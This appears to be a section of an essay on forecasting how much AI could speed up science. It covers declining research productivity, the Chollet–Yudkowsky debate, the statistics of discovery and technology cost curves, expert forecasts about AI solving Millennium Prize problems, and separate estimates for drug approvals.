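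Part of the decline arises because economists define productivity in terms of percentage growth. Suppose a team of plant breeders adds one tonne per hectare to a crop's yield every decade. An increase from two tonnes to three is a 50% gain, but one from nine to ten is only 11%, so the team's measured productivity falls even though it adds the same amount each time. Percentage growth is a reasonable choice because living standards have grown by roughly steady percentages, but a fall in this measure does not mean that scientists are finding fewer things.

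The essay *Ideas getting harder to find does not imply stagnation* points out that growth can continue even as ideas get harder to find. Chip density, for example, kept doubling for decades because companies kept hiring more researchers.

A defender of the rate claim could argue that effort may make no difference, since it rose 18-fold while chips improved no faster. The totals cannot rule this out. Testing it requires cases where effort changed for reasons unrelated to how promising the research was. Quirks in the NIH's grant rules created such cases by accidentally giving some research areas more money than others. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay et al., 2019) used these quirks to estimate that an extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more patents by drug and biotechnology companies, though patents are a crude measure of innovation.

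The growth model can also be used to estimate how much research effort it would take to fit a century of progress into a decade. If research productivity halves with every 13 years' worth of progress, however quickly that progress comes, a century's worth contains 100/13, or about 7.7, halvings. The last steps then take about 2^7.7, or 207, times as much effort as the first. Going ten times as fast also takes ten times the effort at every stage, so effort would have to rise tenfold at once and reach about 2,070 times today's level by the end of the decade. Fitting 50 years' progress into ten would require a final level of only 72 times today's.

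These increases are huge, but MacAskill and Moorhouse estimated that AI research effort could grow 25-fold a year, which would produce a 2,070-fold increase in under two and a half years. However, their estimate covers only thinking, while Bloom and his colleagues counted research done with laboratories, instruments and test subjects, which nobody can multiply 25-fold a year. The 13-year figure is also an average for the whole economy, so the calculation is only a rough guide to biology.

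### Linear progress from exponential inputs

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, drew a more pessimistic lesson from the same history. In *The implausibility of intelligence explosion* (2017), he argued that science is already a self-improving system, since discoveries lead to better tools, which lead to more discoveries. The numbers of scientists and computers have grown exponentially, yet he thought progress had been roughly linear. He wrote that physicists achieved about as much between 1900 and 1950 as between 1950 and 2000. In his view, progress had not sped up because the founders of a field make its easiest discoveries, researchers find it harder to keep up with one another as the field grows, and students need longer training.

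Nobody has a good unit for measuring progress in physics, so "linear" here is a judgement and not a measurement. But suppose Chollet is right. The simplest formula that turns exponential effort into linear progress is

progress = k × ln(effort)

where k is a constant. If effort grows 5% a year, progress rises by 0.049k each year. If effort doubles each year, progress rises by 0.69k, about 14 times as fast. Progress is still linear, but the line is much steeper. Chollet's pattern is therefore bad news for anyone who expects discovery to accelerate without end, but it is compatible with a much faster decade. The formula cannot be exactly right, because it implies that a constant number of scientists would discover nothing at all.

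Eliezer Yudkowsky published a reply to Chollet within weeks. He thought the history of science shows what happens when growing institutions add more people, and that it is a poor guide to what better minds would do. A million chimpanzees, he argued, would not do physics at all, even slowly. He also pointed to AlphaGo Zero, which had just taught itself Go and within days surpassed what people had learned over many centuries. His distinction between more minds and better ones is important, and the speedrun experiments with AI models of different ability support it. But Go is an unusually favourable example, because a program can play millions of games against itself and learn at once who won, while a biologist cannot get results that way.

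The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor updated the pessimistic view in *Could AI slow science?* (2025). They describe a "production-progress paradox", in which scientists published about 500 times as many papers in 2015 as in 1900, yet by many measures progress has been flat or slowing. If something other than output limits science, using AI to write more papers is like adding lanes to a road where the delay is at a tollbooth. They suspect that the limit is human understanding. AI might make things worse by letting scientists get good predictions from a bad theory, as astronomers once did by adding ever more circles to a model with the Earth at its centre.

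Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in mid-2025 about AI that mostly helped researchers search the literature, write programs and fit models to data. Their comparison of papers with progress does not apply easily to a system that solves a problem mathematicians had failed to solve for 90 years, because the solution is itself progress. Their concern about understanding has held up better, as the unread proofs of 2026 illustrate. The paradox is at least as strong a criticism of using papers as a measure as it is of research. If journals reward quantity, scientists will divide the same findings among more papers, and the number of papers will be a poor measure of how many discoveries they make.

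### When luck averages out and when it does not

None of these models includes chance, and for some purposes they don't need to. Suppose a field produces an average of 100 discoveries a decade, all independent and of similar value. The standard deviation of the total is the square root of the average, or 10, so the total will fall between about 80 and 120 about 95% of the time. A forecaster could therefore predict the total with a typical error of about 10% without being able to name any of the discoveries, just as an insurer can predict the number of house fires next year without knowing which houses will burn.

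The number of discoveries varies more, relative to its average, when the average is small. With an average of ten discoveries, the typical variation is about 32%, and with an average of one, there is a 37% chance of none. Amodei estimates that biologists make about ten major discoveries in an ordinary decade. If AI raised this to 100, chance would affect the total proportionally less than it does now.

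But some discoveries are worth far more than others. Suppose that, on average, one of the 100 is worth as much as 100 ordinary ones, like a new antibiotic among many minor findings. The table shows how the decade might turn out.

| Great discoveries | Chance | Approximate total value |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 100 |
| One | 37% | 200 |
| Two or more | 26% | 300 or more |

The number of discoveries is as predictable as before, but their total value now varies by about 50% of its average. Ten times as many discoveries would reduce the variation to 16%, because there would be about ten great ones instead of one.

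In more extreme cases, averaging never makes the total predictable. Suppose that discoveries ten times as valuable are only ten times as rare, with no upper limit. Then the best of ten times as many discoveries will typically be about ten times as valuable, and a single discovery can outweigh much of the rest however many there are. Taleb's claim that one trial in a thousand can bring half of the benefit describes such a case. Nobody can forecast total value well under these conditions, but the same pattern makes extra attempts worth far more than in the earlier calculation about drug candidates, where a thousandfold larger search raised the best draw only from 3.2 to 4.9.

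Uncertainty about the underlying rate of discovery often causes more forecast error than luck does. Suppose a forecaster thinks AI might, with equal probability, leave the rate unchanged, triple it, or multiply it by ten. If the present rate is ten discoveries a decade, the possible averages are 10, 30 and 100. The overall average is about 47, but none of the three cases is likely to produce a number near that. This uncertainty does not average out over a larger number of discoveries, because they all depend on the same unknown rate. The forecaster would do better to report the three cases separately than to give the average.

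### How predictable the cost of a technology is

Technology costs can be used to test how well people can forecast progress without knowing where it will come from. In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) studied historical data on 53 technologies, many of whose costs have fallen by a roughly steady percentage each year. Their model is a random walk with drift. Each year the cost falls by its usual percentage, plus or minus a random shock, and the next year starts from wherever the cost has ended up. They made forecasts as of various past dates, using only the data available by then, and compared them with what happened. Across many technologies and periods, the errors followed a single pattern that the model had predicted.

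In the simplest version of the model, the typical error of a forecast on a logarithmic scale is

K × √(τ + τ²/m)

where K is the size of a typical yearly shock, τ is the number of years ahead, and m is the number of past yearly changes used to estimate the trend. The first term under the root comes from future shocks. The second comes from not knowing the true trend, and it grows faster.

If a technology's cost has fallen 10% a year for ten years, with typical shocks of about 10%, the best forecast is that in ten years it will cost 35% of what it does now. The typical error is 0.1 × √20, or 0.45, which is a factor of about 1.6 either way. The cost therefore has roughly a two-thirds chance of being between 22% and 55% of today's. This range is wide but still useful, because it shows that a large fall is very likely. Farmer and Lafond's full model also lets one year's shock affect the next,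 which changes the size of the errors.

The result shows that some forecasts of progress can be useful even when the inventions behind it are unpredictable. Nobody in 1990 could have listed the improvements that would make solar panels cheap. But the study covers technologies that already existed and had good cost records, so it does not measure how well anyone can predict when a new one will arrive.

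*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) compared these forecasts with ones based on Wright's law, which holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time total production doubles. Wright's law did only slightly better, and the two methods usually erred in the same direction. This is probably because production normally grows steadily, so both methods extend much the same curve. The data therefore contain little evidence about what happens when effort suddenly grows far faster than before, which is what a forecaster of AI-driven progress most needs to know.

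### Forecasts that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem

Shortly before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, some forecasters estimated when that would happen and how likely it was. The Forecasting Research Institute runs a panel called LEAP, which includes AI experts, economists and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting contests). LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) reports what 277 experts answered in August and September 2025 when asked whether AI would solve one of the problems or substantially help to solve one. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the answers of Dan Mayland, who works with the panel.

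For comparison, the last column of the table shows the chance that anyone, with or without AI, would solve another of the problems if the old rate of one solution in 25 years continued.

| By the end of | Median expert | Mayland | Old rate of solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 2% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 40% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 80% | 46% |

OpenAI published its solution to the Navier–Stokes problem on 8 September 2026, less than a year after the survey closed, and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. Events with a 10% chance sometimes happen, so one surprise does not prove that the experts judged badly. But it is evidence in favour of the quarter of experts who gave at least a 50% chance by 2030 over the quarter who gave 10% or less.

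The question's wording makes the forecasts awkward to score. As Mayland noticed, it counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute accepts the solution, which the institute's rules don't allow until at least two years after publication. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI claims to have solved Navier-Stokes problem* quotes the institute's president calling the process "deliberately unhurried". Mayland's 2% for 2027 will therefore almost certainly count as a good forecast, even though AI solved two of the problems in 2026. Some of the experts may also have given low figures because of this delay.

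But according to LEAP, those with low forecasts often argued instead that the problems needed deep new concepts, or that AI would need an entirely new architecture to solve them. One expert wrote that the current generation of models could not do such creative mathematics. That may have been true of the models of 2025, but it was a poor guide to those of 2026. Others relied on the record of one solution in 25 years. The median forecasts for 2027 and 2030 are very close to what extrapolating that record alone would give, perhaps by coincidence. Anyone who thinks breakthroughs cannot be foreseen, and so expects them at the usual pace, will arrive at similar numbers.

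Forecasters on the website Metaculus moved in the wrong direction before OpenAI's announcement. Metaculus' *When will an AI system, operating independently, solve or determine the undecidability* (2024) asks when an AI will solve a Millennium Prize problem on its own and have the proof published in a peer-reviewed journal. The median answer was December 2033 in January 2025, and December 2035 by June 2026, three months before the announcement. The wording is strict and only 17 people had answered, so this is weak evidence about forecasters in general. On a question by the user isinlor (2020), 230 forecasters put the chance that AI would solve the next Millennium Prize problem at 38% in November 2025.

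Some people did much better. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said in January 2025 that his company was close to solving one of the problems and would do it within "a year or year and a half". His date was off by only about two months, though a rival company solved the problem first. The president of the Clay Institute said in June 2025 that AI was very far from saying anything serious about any of the problems. In May 2026, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) included one contributor's bet that mathematical AI would not soon plateau, and that it would soon solve many problems that nobody could dismiss as easier than expected. The contributor named no problem or method, and the bet came true within six months.

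On 1 September 2026, after rumours that a rival had solved two of the Millennium Prize problems, OpenAI set a new model to work on all six that remained. "We didn't expect it to solve any," said the researcher Noam Brown, quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026). When the Navier–Stokes work looked promising, OpenAI expanded the effort from about 100 AI agents to as many as 10,000, and they reached a solution after about 88 hours, at a cost of millions of dollars. To predict the date, a forecaster would have had to foresee the model's ability, the rumour that helped prompt the attempt, and the company's willingness to spend roughly 1,000 times as much as on its earlier mathematical results.

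Experts have also predicted breakthroughs far too early. In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that within ten years a computer would be the world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. Chess took until 1997, and the theorem arguably took longer. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still employ radiologists. Forecasters will look too cautious if we only count famous problems that AI has just solved, and too optimistic if we only count promised medical revolutions. Unpredictability is a reason to expect errors in both directions, so it doesn't support a confident forecast that progress will continue at its old pace.

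### Separate estimates for separate fields

A single figure for how much AI will speed up science hides large differences between fields. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* notes that most of the recent discoveries made with AI have been in areas where people can check results relatively quickly. The LEAP panel forecast medicine separately. The median expert expected drugs discovered with AI to make up 5% of sales of recently approved drugs in 2030 and 25% in 2040. The superforecasters expected 45% in 2040, although they were no more optimistic than the experts about mathematics in 2030.

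A forecaster can show the reasons for such differences by estimating the number of attempts, the hit rate and the testing time separately. Suppose that 100 drugs enter human trials each year, that regulators approve 12% of them, and that trials and approval take ten years. Suppose that AI then triples the number of candidates, and clinics can test them all. A more optimistic forecaster might assume that AI also raises the hit rate to 19%, the figure calculated earlier for drugs that do much better than average in Phase 2. So far, AI-discovered drugs have shown a clearer advantage in Phase 1 than in Phase 2, where several forecasters on the LEAP panel thought it disappeared. The table gives total approvals, including those for drugs already in trials at the start.

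| Assumption | Approvals in the first 10 years | Approvals in the first 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 120 | 180 |
| Three times as many candidates | 120 | 300 |
| Also a hit rate of 19% | 120 | 405 |
| Also trials of five years for new candidates | 405 | 690 |

If trials take ten years, even a large improvement in discovery doesn't affect approvals in the first decade. After that, approvals come almost five times as fast. Someone who looked only at the first ten years would conclude that AI had failed, and someone who counted only candidates would expect cures far too soon. For mathematics, the same method would use a testing time of a few hours or days, so any increase in successful attempts should show up almost at once.

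The assumptions matter much more than luck. For an expected 405 approvals, chance alone would typically move the total by about 20, or 5%, whereas the rows of the table differ by hundreds. A forecaster who is unsure of the assumptions should therefore give a wide range. If AI might multiply the number of candidates by anything from one to five, and the hit rate by anything from one to two, yearly approvals could eventually be anywhere from unchanged to ten times as high. Clinics may be unable to test five times as many drugs, which would make the lower half of that range more likely. The drugs' total value to patients is even less certain than their number, because it may depend mostly on whether two or three of them turn out to be as important as penicillin.
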